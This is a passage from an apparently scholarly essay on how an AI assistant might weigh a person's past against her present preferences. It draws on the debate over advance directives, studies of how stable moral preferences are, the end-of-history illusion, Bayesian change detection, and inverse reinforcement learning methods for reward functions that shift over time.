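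This feature is worrying when an instruction could cause serious suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that the later self's weight relative to the present one is 1/(1 + x), where x is how strongly she will object. Her objection then contributes x/(1 + x) to the comparison, which is always less than 1. If the present self favours the instruction by 1 or more, no future objection, however strong, would make it wrong to give. A limit on what people can impose on their later selves would therefore need another basis, such as the duties Dresser describes.

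### What separates a binding instruction from an outdated one

Both sides in the dispute about dementia accept that it matters whether the person foresaw the change. Dworkin requires a decision that contemplated the patient's present circumstances, and Dresser's doubts about directives are persuasive partly because people foresee those circumstances badly. Alice certainly foresaw that she would ask for unhealthy food, but she may not have thought about asking for it after she had recovered. When she gave the instruction, the assistant could have asked whether she meant it to cover that case.

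Dworkin also requires that the earlier self intended to bind the later one. "Refuse if I ask" expresses that intention, but "I'm trying to eat better" expresses only a desire that Alice might later lose. Dresser does not think the intention is always enough, and Pettigrew thinks a past self can deserve weight without having intended to bind anyone.

Dworkin requires competence but not long deliberation, because he thinks autonomy protects even the careless choices of competent people. People who side with the later self have more reason to insist on reflection, because someone who signs a directive in a hurry is more likely to be wrong about what her later life would be like.

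The sharpest disagreement is over who can revoke an instruction. Dworkin lets any competent person do so, and Jaworska's argument could extend this power to people who can still value things. Pyotr and Fernando deliberately gave up that power. Alice need not go that far, because a designer could let her cancel her instruction at any time, with effect from the next day. Most cravings would pass by then, while a real change of mind would usually last. Dworkin might object even to a day's delay, but it would burden Alice very little.

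The other conditions should also be more demanding when the later self has more to lose. Alice can still order the food herself if her assistant refuses, whereas Margo could die if her doctors withhold treatment. For Dresser, a loss like Margo's can be a reason to set a directive aside. Dworkin thinks it doesn't change what autonomy requires, though it may give us a reason to act against autonomy. Pettigrew counts the loss among the later self's utilities, so its influence depends on how much weight that self is given. It seems reasonable to let an assistant enforce a diet on much weaker evidence than a hospital would need before letting a contented patient die.

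The woman in the log gave no binding instruction, so nothing on this view prevents the assistant from planning band practice in month 25.

Suppose, however, that in month 1 she had foreseen this change and told the assistant to keep one evening a week for study even if she later asked to spend it with the band, and that she stood by this until month 18. Dworkin's argument would still favour releasing the evening as soon as she asked, since she is competent. Suppose also that she favoured keeping the evening by 1.39 in each of the first eighteen months and opposed it by 1.39 in each of the last six. Under a weighted average, the assistant should then keep it only if the first eighteen months have more than half of the total weight. With equal weights they have three quarters, so the assistant should keep the evening for study. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, counting back from month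 24, they have about 49 per cent, so it should let her spend the evening with the band.

If she never asks the assistant to release the evening, its only evidence is what she chooses to do. When she starts going to band practice, the assistant can't tell whether she has given up the rule or is breaking one she still wants it to enforce.

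## Telling a changed mind from an unsteady answer

Every view so far depends on knowing whether a desire has changed. A concurrentist needs to know what the person wants now, someone who counts past desires needs to know which ones she has lost, and anyone holding her to an earlier instruction has to tell a change of mind from a craving. But people also answer the same question differently when nothing about them has changed. For example, the woman in the log chose band practice on 36 of her first 180 evenings, but we wouldn't say she changed her mind each time.

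### The same question, up to ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured how steady people's moral judgments are over a week or two. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many years of life the patient would gain, how many children depended on them, and how much they drank before the diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions.

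Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the facts split four against four. A participant's *response stability* on a comparison is the share of times she gave her more frequent answer, so someone who chose patient A eight times in ten scores 0.8. On average, participants reversed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), ran ten sessions but had fewer than 50 participants.

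Response stability takes no account of order. Someone who chooses A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does someone who tosses a coin each time, although only the first looks like a person who changed her mind. Keswani and colleagues therefore used a second measure, *model stability*. From each session's 60 answers they estimated how much weight the participant gave to each fact, and then compared what the weights from two sessions predicted for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

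model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two sessions' weights agree on 85 per cent of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it is probably the study's best evidence of real change. Sixty noisy answers will produce somewhat different weights each time even if the person never changes, but there is no obvious reason for this noise to increase with the gap between sessions, unless people also became more careless towards the end.

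Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are not just random noise, because they were more common when a participant found the comparison difficult, used more of the facts or took longer to answer. The point about difficulty is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted a comparison as difficult if the participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, even a person with completely fixed preferences reverses her answers most often when the scores are close.

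### Four kinds of participant

The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Estimated weights | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They started with simple rules and relied more and more on the most important fact |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They did the same, but started with more complex rules |
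| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They used many facts throughout and changed little |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They used many facts and changed how much weight they gave each one |

Each pattern has more than one explanation. People who came to rely on a single fact may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. People in the last group may have been revising their views, but they also answered faster than the third group, which suggests less deliberation. The paper reports that the change in the last group's weights rose strongly with the number of sessions. But this change is measured as a running total, which can never fall, so the comparison with other groups is more informative than the rise itself.

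The researchers then trained AI models to predict the participants' answers. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group steady on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as more questions separated them from the training session. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of a person who picks the same patient eight times in ten will be wrong the other two times.

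Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a system should match people's earlier or later preferences depends on why their answers changed. The earlier answers are the better guide if people simplified their rules because they were tired, and the later ones are better if they did so because they had learned what they thought. People who are still unsettled might need more questions, or a chance to see where they contradicted themselves. But the researchers found that even several sessions of choices rarely show which explanation is right for a particular person. They studied laypeople making hypothetical choices over days, and they note that preferences may change more over longer periods.

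### How many contrary evenings are enough

It is easier to see how evidence of a change builds up if we simplify the log. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the woman still prefers study, and chooses it 80 per cent of the time, or her goal has just flipped, and she chooses it 20 per cent of the time. Before seeing any new choices, the assistant gives the flip a 2 per cent chance. Each evening of band practice is four times as likely if her goal has flipped as if it hasn't (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of a flip by four:

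odds of a flip after n band evenings = (0.02 / 0.98) × 4ⁿ

The probability that her goal has flipped is about 7.5 per cent after one such evening, 25 per cent after two, 57 per cent after three and 84 per cent after four. An evening of study divides the odds by four, which cancels one evening of band practice.

How quickly the assistant should change its mind depends on its prior (the probability it gave to a flip before it saw the new choices) and on how noisy her choices are. The table gives the number of band evenings in a row that would make a flip more likely than not.

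| Prior chance of a flip | Chooses study 90% before, 10% after | 80% before, 20% after | 60% before, 40% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how noisy the person's answers are. If someone departs from her usual answer 6 per cent of the time, the lowest average in the kidney study, a single contrary answer raises the probability that she has changed her mind from 2 per cent to about 24 per cent, rather than to 7.5 per cent. An assistant should therefore react much faster to a surprising answer when the person has always been consistent on that question.

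The right prior is harder to know. An assistant that put the chance of a changed goal at 2 per cent before every choice would be assuming that she changes her goal about once every 50 choices, or five months. It would also raise false alarms, because even if her goal never changed, she would, on average, choose band practice three times in a row about once in her first 180 choices. The full log has one change in 240 choices, which suggests a prior nearer 0.4 per cent. With that prior, the assistant would need four band evenings in a row to conclude that her goal had changed. Switching models, which infer a sequence of goals from behaviour, update the chance of a change after every choice.

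Designers who set the prior by intuition may set it too low, at least if people underestimate changes in preferences as they do changes in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But in surveys that followed about 167,000 people, average changes in personality were comparable to, and often larger than, changes in things like income and health.

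How probable a flip must be before the assistant acts on it depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly giving up her study evenings would be three times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the assistant should wait until the probability passes 75 per cent rather than 50, which takes four band evenings at the original settings.

By the end of month 19 the woman has chosen band practice eight times and study twice. The two study evenings cancel two of the others, which leaves six, and the probability of a flip is about 98.8 per cent. That figure is much too high, because the calculation allows for only two possibilities. Eight evenings in ten would be extremely unlikely if her habits were exactly as before, but not if the band had a concert that month. Her choices are therefore very unlikely to be just noise, but she may not have a new goal.

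### Four reasons for the same choices

Even a clear change in the woman's choices has at least four possible reasons. Her desires may have changed, because she has lost interest in medicine or fallen in love with music. She may have a new belief, for example that her grades are too low for medical school. Her circumstances may have changed, perhaps because the library now closes at five. Or her will may be failing, so that she means to study every evening but gives in when her friends call.

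A little algebra shows why a new belief can look exactly like a new desire. Suppose she studies only in order to become a doctor. The reward of an evening of study is then

r(study) = p · D

where p is how much she thinks the evening raises her chance of becoming a doctor, and D is how much she wants to be one. Only the product affects her choices. If she comes to think that studying helps half as much, she will behave exactly as if she wanted to be a doctor half as much.

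More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the explanations. If all four predict that she will study two evenings in ten, then what she does on each new evening is equally likely under all of them, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An assistant that initially assigned a new desire twice the probability of a lapse of will would still do so after ten thousand evenings.

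The log contains only what she did each evening, so other evidence might help explain why she stopped studying. If the library starts staying open late and she goes back to studying, her circumstances were probably why she stopped. If she books study evenings on Sunday and skips them on Thursday, a lapse of will becomes more likely, though she may just be bad at planning.

Her wish to be a doctor is a past desire only if her desires have changed. If the library's hours are the problem, she still wants to be a doctor, and the assistant can plan band practice until the hours change without assuming she has given up on medicine. If she is wrong about her grades, it should tell her so before planning anything. If her will is failing, she may be like Bill on his deathbed, and even someone who counts only present desires could have good reason to protect her study evenings.

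### What asking adds

The assistant could ask her why she has stopped studying, and her answer could distinguish between explanations that no number of observed evenings could. Keswani and colleagues call for evidence about people's reasons as well as their choices. Asking can also save time. Suppose the assistant asks whether she has lost interest in medicine, and people answer such questions correctly nine times in ten. A yes after two band evenings would multiply the odds of a flip by nine, raising its probability from about 25 to about 75 per cent.

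But people's reports about themselves can mislead. In the kidney study, participants who relied on very few facts still reported that more facts had mattered. If the woman lists five reasons for joining the band, perhaps only one made any difference. People also seem to misjudge how much they have changed and how much they will change.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) provides the best-known evidence for this, from studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some then reported whether each had been the same ten years earlier, while others predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. People generally predicted fewer changes than people ten years older reported for the same decade of life. In another study, people said they would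 pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the research relied on people's memories of their past selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They took a separate group of 3,808 adults who had completed a personality test twice, about a decade apart, and found a correlation of 0.52 between the two results. In their own sample, present personality correlated 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. A higher correlation means less change, so people seemed to remember fairly well how much they had changed but to predict too little change.

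The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more serious problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Suppose someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points in ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best prediction is 50, which looks as if she expects no change. Similarly, if she thinks each of five favourites has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, she may reasonably answer "the same" five times while expecting two of them to change. The objection doesn't apply to a smaller study in which 1,163 people rated how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. They too expected less change than people ten years older reported, so the illusion is probably real, but smaller than the headline results suggest.

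A later dispute concerned life satisfaction, which raises the same measurement problem even though it is not a preference. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans through three surveys about nine years apart. Only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same surveys and concluded that people do underestimate how much they will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that people do underestimate the average size of the changes if direction is ignored. By that measure, people predicted an average change of 0.82 on an eleven-point scale and experienced one of 0.97. When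 direction is counted, they expected too much improvement on average.

Some of that small gap may be noise. People rarely give the same rating twice, even when nothing has changed, and this makes the difference between two surveys look larger. The noise affects predictions less, because people made them in the same survey in which they rated their present lives. Researchers who study whether people foresee their own changes therefore have the same problem as the assistant, which is telling a changed mind from an unsteady answer.

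*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested 155 students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, participants remembered less change in their personality, values and performance than the tests had recorded, and predicted even less. The one exception was a ten-item personality test, which was also the more reliable of the study's two personality tests. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if noise accounted for part of the change on the other measures.

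They also found that people fail to foresee changes for the worse. Students whose personality ratings fell over the year dropped by about 12 points out of 100 on average, but they had predicted a rise of about 4. If the woman in the log is failing to keep to her own plans, she may sincerely predict that she will be studying again next month.

These findings suggest that the assistant should ask her what she wants now, in the same words it used before, and compare the two answers, rather than rely on asking whether she has changed. She may remember too little of the change, and the assistant has a dated record that she lacks. It could then show her both answers and ask what happened in between. If she says in month 25 that she still wants to be a doctor and will go back to studying after the summer, the assistant has good evidence that she still has the wish, but much weaker evidence that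 she will start studying again in September.

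## What inverse reinforcement learning infers when goals shift

An assistant often cannot ask the woman in the log what happened, so it has to infer what she wants from what she did. Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way to do this. It usually assumes that a single reward function produced the whole record. If her goal changed in month 19, that assumption is false, but the method still returns a single reward function.

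### One reward for the whole record

Even when a person's goal stays the same, many reward functions can explain what she does. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from one place to another. It may like the second place or just dislike the first. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with such ambiguities by assuming as little as possible. They use the most random pattern of choice that matches the record of behavior in the respects the designer measures.

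To apply the method, the designer lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action leads. She guesses a reward function r and works backwards from the last step to find out how someone with that reward would behave:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a in s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is how good action a is in situation s, including what follows, s′ is the next situation, and V is the value of being in a situation. The number γ sets how much the person cares about each later step; it does not discount old records. The designer then compares these probabilities with what the person did and adjusts r until no change makes the record more probable. These equations belong to a refinement in which the person knows only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this refinement the most popular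 formulation of inverse reinforcement learning in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

If we treat each evening in the log as a separate decision, V drops out and the last equation becomes the Bradley–Terry rule. Let d be the reward of study minus the reward of band practice, and p(d) the chance of study that follows from it. The woman chose study on 156 of 240 evenings, so the logarithm of the record's probability is

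L(d) = 156 · log p(d) + 84 · log(1 − p(d))

The slope of the log-likelihood is 156 − 240 · p(d), which is zero when p(d) is 0.65. The best single reward function therefore puts study ahead by log(0.65/0.35), or +0.62. An assistant that relied on it would plan study for month 25 and predict that she would choose study 65 per cent of the time, but she now chooses it 20 per cent of the time.

Fitting the two periods separately gives +1.39 for months 1–18 and −1.39 for months 19–24, and makes the record about 2 × 10¹⁵ times more probable than the pooled fit does. Nobody could detect the change from the pooled figure alone, because a woman who mildly preferred study for the whole two years would produce the same +0.62. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of AI models that adapt to past behaviour supplied in their input, similarly warns that behaviour that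 was best before a reward changed can be actively misleading afterwards.

The pooled fit is a poor way to give weight to every month, though it might appeal to someone who thinks past desires count. Giving the 24 monthly reward functions equal weight puts study ahead by 0.69, which is close to the pooled fit's +0.62 only because her preferences were moderate. If she had chosen study 99 per cent of the time in the first period and 1 per cent in the second, equal weights would put study ahead by 2.30, but the pooled fit would put it ahead by only 1.07. Pooling treats her change of goal as indecision, and the resulting error is larger the more decisive she was in each period.

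### Rewards that drift

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) let the reward change gradually. They applied their method to recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 junctions and end points, and one end point supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. A fixed reward for each location can't describe a mouse that runs to the water, drinks and then leaves.

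They assume that the reward at each moment is a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a value to every location:

r(t, s) = Σ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s)

The maps uₖ stay the same, while their weights αₖ(t) change by a small random amount at each time step. The algorithm estimates both from the mouse's path and must re-solve the planning equations for every time step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), which proposes a rival method, says this one gave the best predictions of animal behaviour at the time.

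Small random steps are a reasonable model of growing thirst, but less suitable for someone who changes her mind overnight. If the steps follow a normal distribution, the model penalises each in proportion to its square. The woman's reward difference fell by 2.77 between months 18 and 19. The penalty for a single step of that size is 2.77², or about 7.7 units, but for four equal steps it is only about 1.9 in total. The inferred decline will therefore be gradual unless the data rule that out. The estimates might show her already losing interest in month 17, or still half attached to studying in month 20.

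A successor, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), first describes behaviour as a changing mixture of recurring patterns, then infers the changing reward weights from that mixture. The second step is practical only when there are few enough possible situations to list, so the recovered rewards were tested only in such settings.

### Rewards that switch

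The competing 2023 approach instead assumes that an animal has a small number of distinct goals and switches between them. The observer can't see which goal is active. The chance of each goal coming next depends only on the current goal, so the sequence of goals is a Markov chain. Its results, including those from tests on mice choosing between two options, suggested that sudden switches describe changes of intention better than smooth variation does.

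Methods of this kind usually alternate between two calculations. Suppose an assistant has a provisional reward function for a study goal and another for a band goal. It first estimates the probability that each goal was active on each evening. With the habits assumed in the earlier Bayesian example, an evening of band practice raises the probability that the band goal was active from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent. The assistant then refits both reward functions, counting that evening as 0.63 of an observation for the band goal and 0.37 for the study goal. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates converge.

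In a Markov chain, the chance of switching goals doesn't depend on how long the current goal has lasted or how badly it has gone, so a student would be as likely to give up after one failed exam as after five. Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let recent history affect both the switches and the rewards, and report better results than models that ignore history. But their method treats each possible recent history as a separate situation, so just two steps of history in the labyrinth produce 16,129 situations.

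Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this by training a small neural network to summarise the history. They tested it on a simulated agent that heads for a goal and meets barriers. Each barrier raises the agent's chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The network's estimates followed the agent's growing frustration and switched sharply after repeated setbacks. For the goal of giving up, their method had an average error of 5.60, against 6.74 for a method that fits one fixed reward. For the original goal, the fixed reward was more accurate, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues say their method recovered both goals most accurately. So a single fixed reward can describe a person's main goal quite well and still misrepresent the one that replaced it.

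In the mouse labyrinth, the new method inferred three goals, which the researchers call water, home and exploration. Its average log-likelihood on runs not used for fitting was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these are averages per move, as their size suggests, the typical probability assigned to the move a mouse made was about 52 per cent with the new method, 48 per cent with Ke and colleagues' method, and 42 per cent with one fixed goal.

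However, the researchers had to choose the number of goals. Four goals predicted the mice's behaviour better than three (−0.59), and six better still (−0.52). Sheng and colleagues stayed with three because the mice had two obvious aims, adding more goals improved predictions less, and Ke and colleagues had also reported their main results for three. In recordings of robot arms, adding goals eventually divided the movements into fragments that nobody could name. The researchers also penalised rapid switching between goals in the mouse data but set the penalties to zero everywhere else. So the number of goals a person seems to have had, and how often she seems to have switched between them, depend partly on settings that predictive accuracy alone does not determine.

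### Dividing the record and keeping up with it

In *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, Yang, Gao and Chi (2023) divide a record of someone's decisions into stretches and learn a separate pattern for each kind of stretch. They assume that the person had different reward functions at different stages, as investors tend to become more cautious with age. They apply the method to doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

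The algorithm groups short windows of a patient's measurements that have similar patterns. It then groups the resulting stretches by how the doctors acted, estimates a reward for the broader pattern of stages and decisions, and uses that estimate to improve the division. The penalty for putting neighbouring measurements in different groups shrinks as the time between them grows. An assistant could use a similar penalty, since someone is more likely to have changed her mind after two months of silence than overnight. Yang and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed five others on sepsis treatment.

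Dividing a completed record is easier than noticing a change as it happens. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) study an observer that watches learning algorithms adjust themselves towards higher reward. The observer estimates the reward from the direction of these adjustments, which are more informative than a list of choices. To keep up with changes in real time, it corrects its estimate after each observation, using a constant step size.

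We can see why this matters by applying a much simpler rule to the log. After each evening, the assistant updates its estimate p of how often the woman chooses study:

p ← p + μ · (x − p)

where x is 1 if she studied and 0 if she didn't. If μ is 1/n at the nth choice, p is the plain average and ends at 65 per cent. If μ is always 0.1, which amounts to discounting old choices exponentially, p falls to about 20 per cent by the end of month 24. The disadvantage is that p would typically wander about 9 percentage points from the truth even if her goal never changed. With μ at 0.01 it would wander only about 3 points, but after six months of band practice it would still be about 53 per cent.

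Krishnamurthy and Yin prove how the estimate behaves in the long run when the reward jumps at random moments. They cover rewards that change more slowly than the estimate adapts, at the same rate, and faster. When the rates match, the estimate never settles on a predictable path, because its target keeps jumping while it is still adjusting. The observer has to choose the step size, which sets how fast the estimate adapts, without knowing how often the reward jumps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) includes this analysis in a longer treatment.

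### Why almost any behaviour fits

All these methods need some assumption about how rewards change, because without one the data hardly limit the answer. Shehab and colleagues start from a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch published in 2021. Let π(t, a, s) be the probability that a person takes action a in situation s at time t. If the reward may be different at every step, then however these probabilities vary over time, the following reward function explains them perfectly:

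r(t, s, a) = log π(t, a, s) + ν(t, s) − γ · E[ν(t+1, s′)]

The function ν gives the value of being in each situation at each time. It can take any values, provided it is zero at the end. The simplest choice is zero throughout, which makes each action's reward the logarithm of its probability.

Because we are free to choose ν, we can explain the woman's studying with or without appealing to her wish to be a doctor. Suppose an evening of study leaves her better placed for medical school. If we choose ν so that being better placed is worth 1.39 to her, the reward for studying itself is no higher than the reward for band practice, and she studied only for the sake of her career. If we set ν to zero, she studied because she preferred studying. Both accounts predict the same choices, so a desire theorist who counts only what people want for its own sake needs to know which is right but cannot learn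 it from her evening choices.

A designer who allowed a new reward function every evening could explain each choice perfectly by saying that the woman wanted whatever she did. That would imply an average of about 77 changes of mind in two years. To avoid this, the designer can subtract a penalty for each change from the log-likelihood and choose the explanation with the highest score. The penalty plays the same role as the prior chance of a flip in the earlier Bayesian example. A penalty of c corresponds to assuming one change in about 1 + eᶜ evenings.

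| Penalty per change | Assumed time between changes | Conclusion after month 19 | Conclusion after month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 evenings | Her goal has flipped, and she probably had several brief changes before that | The same |
| 4 | 5½ months | Her goal has flipped | Her goal flipped in month 19 |
| 10 | 180 years | No change yet | Her goal flipped in month 19 |
| 40 | Longer than any life | No change | No change, and study is ahead by 0.62 |

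Allowing one change improves the log-likelihood by about 7.7 at the end of month 19 and by about 35.3 at the end of month 24. By month 24, any penalty from about 3 to 35 leads to the same conclusion, so the designer does not need to choose it very carefully. The penalty matters much more in month 19, when the assistant has to act on evidence from only ten new choices. It would also keep mattering for someone who changed her mind every few weeks, because no single goal would last long enough to provide much evidence.

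Shehab and colleagues take the preference for stability further and look for the explanation in which the reward function changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends one reward function backwards until it no longer fits, then starts a new one there and repeats this until it reaches the beginning. They prove that no other explanation has fewer changes.

In a test on a simulated agent whose reward changed five times in 50 steps, the algorithm found all five changes when given the agent's exact choice probabilities. It also found all five from eight million recorded runs, but only 1.1 on average from 200,000. With less data, the algorithm allows a larger margin of error, so a history with fewer changes can fit.

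The woman's log is far too short for a cautious version of this rule. The error margin that Shehab and colleagues start from, for a probability estimated from n choices with confidence δ, is

ε = √( ln(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n )

For ten choices and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.43. Her chance of choosing study could be from 37 to 100 per cent in each early month and from 0 to 63 per cent in each late one. A constant 50 per cent fits all 24 months, so an assistant that checked each month separately and looked for the fewest changes would find none. With 21 choices a month, it would find one change. An assistant could also find the change by grouping the evenings into longer blocks, but it would have to decide where the blocks begin and end.

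Allowing the reward to change doesn't always produce better results. In another test, Shehab and colleagues used rewards that drifted in the way Ashwood's method assumes, and measured how well each method's learned reward predicted good behaviour in altered surroundings. Ashwood's method did slightly worse than a fixed reward in a grid with added barriers, but better in a grid with squares that trapped the agent. The researchers had given the fixed-reward method the true features, which helped it. Their own method, which assumes that all the rewards combine a few shared features, did best in both grids.

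Economists have a test for whether a record of someone's choices requires a change of reward to explain it. The test is based on a theorem by Sydney Afriat, and Krishnamurthy applies it to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose that in one month a study session costs £1 and a band session £2, and a woman buys two study sessions and four band sessions for £10. The next month the prices are reversed, and she buys four study sessions and two band sessions, again for £10. In each month, she could have bought the other month's combination for £8. If she always prefers more sessions to fewer, no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases.

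The test doesn't need an assumed rate of change, but it misses many real changes. If both kinds of session had cost £1 throughout, she could have switched completely from study to band practice and still passed, because someone indifferent between them could have made the same purchases. The log has no prices, so no choices in it could fail the test. The basic test also doesn't allow for careless choices, though Krishnamurthy describes versions that allow for errors in the observations.

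### Fixed goals that look like shifting ones

A method that expects goals to change may infer changes in someone whose goals are stable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine a diner who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She may have preferred the café all along and given in to temptation, but a switching model could easily infer that she wanted the café for the first part of the walk and doughnuts for the rest.

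They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of something by 1 + kd, where d is how long she must wait for it and k is how impatient she is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But she values $100 after 30 days at 3.23 and $110 after 31 days at 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day she will abandon that plan and take the $100, even though she values money as she did before.

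Only some people foresee this. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the café, not realising that she will weaken when she smells the doughnuts. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model takes many possible combinations of what the diner likes, what she believes, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how randomly she acts. It computes how probable her route would be under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which combinations are most likely.

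In one example, a diner eats at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and takes the long way round to the café on the third. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and that the third trip was a random error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, since few people would take a detour to avoid a place they simply liked better. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The paper calls this a majority, but the reported margin is 7 points either way, so the result could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment with 120 people who already knew that the diner had preferred the café in the past. They gave their highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

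The woman in the log might be in a similar position. Suppose band practice is worth 3 to her that same evening, and studying is worth 4 but benefits her only the next day. If k is again 1, on Sunday she values Thursday's band practice at 3/5 and Thursday's studying at 4/6, so she plans to study. On Thursday the values are 3 and 4/2, so she goes to band practice. An assistant that inferred a reward difference of −1.39 from her evenings would predict her behavior correctly but be wrong about which activity she values more. Evidence of how she plans her week could reveal the error, as the long route does for the diner.

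Evans and colleagues' model also depends on equating what a person prefers with how she would value things if delay made no difference. This favours the plan she makes in advance over the choice she makes at the time. Someone who thinks a competent person should be free to change her mind at the last minute may reject this and regard the Thursday choice as equally hers.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward function of someone who discounts in this way, from observation alone, to identify the best course of action for her. Evans and colleagues still reach definite probabilities because they begin with assumptions about which likes, beliefs and levels of impatience are possible. When several explanations remain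 plausible, their model keeps all of them, which seems right.

People also behave differently as they learn. A beginner who tries five ways of revising for an exam may have wanted to pass it all along. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) infers the fixed reward of an agent that is still improving. It groups neighbouring runs and treats the agent's behaviour as constant within each group. Larger groups reduce sampling error but mix behaviour from more distant stages of learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can reliably infer what a learner wants under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

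A fixed rule can also refer to the past. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring rewards that depend on what has already happened, such as a reward for going home only after fetching water. Someone with this rule has one unchanging goal, but a model based only on the current situation would need two goals to explain their behavior. The mice in the labyrinth may be like this, since an animal that leaves the water after drinking has not stopped caring about water. At every stage, the doctors treating sepsis probably want their patients to recover, even though they treat early infection and severe shock differently. And if the woman had always intended to study for eighteen months and then try music, she didn't change her mind in month 19. So researchers who report shifting goals may not have found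 any past desires in the sense that matters to a desire theorist.

### A history of reward functions

When these methods work well, they return a history of reward functions. The researchers judge these histories mainly by how well they predict behaviour or recover rewards that the researchers themselves specified. Neither test determines which reward function an assistant should serve in month 25, so the designer still has to choose the weights w(t).

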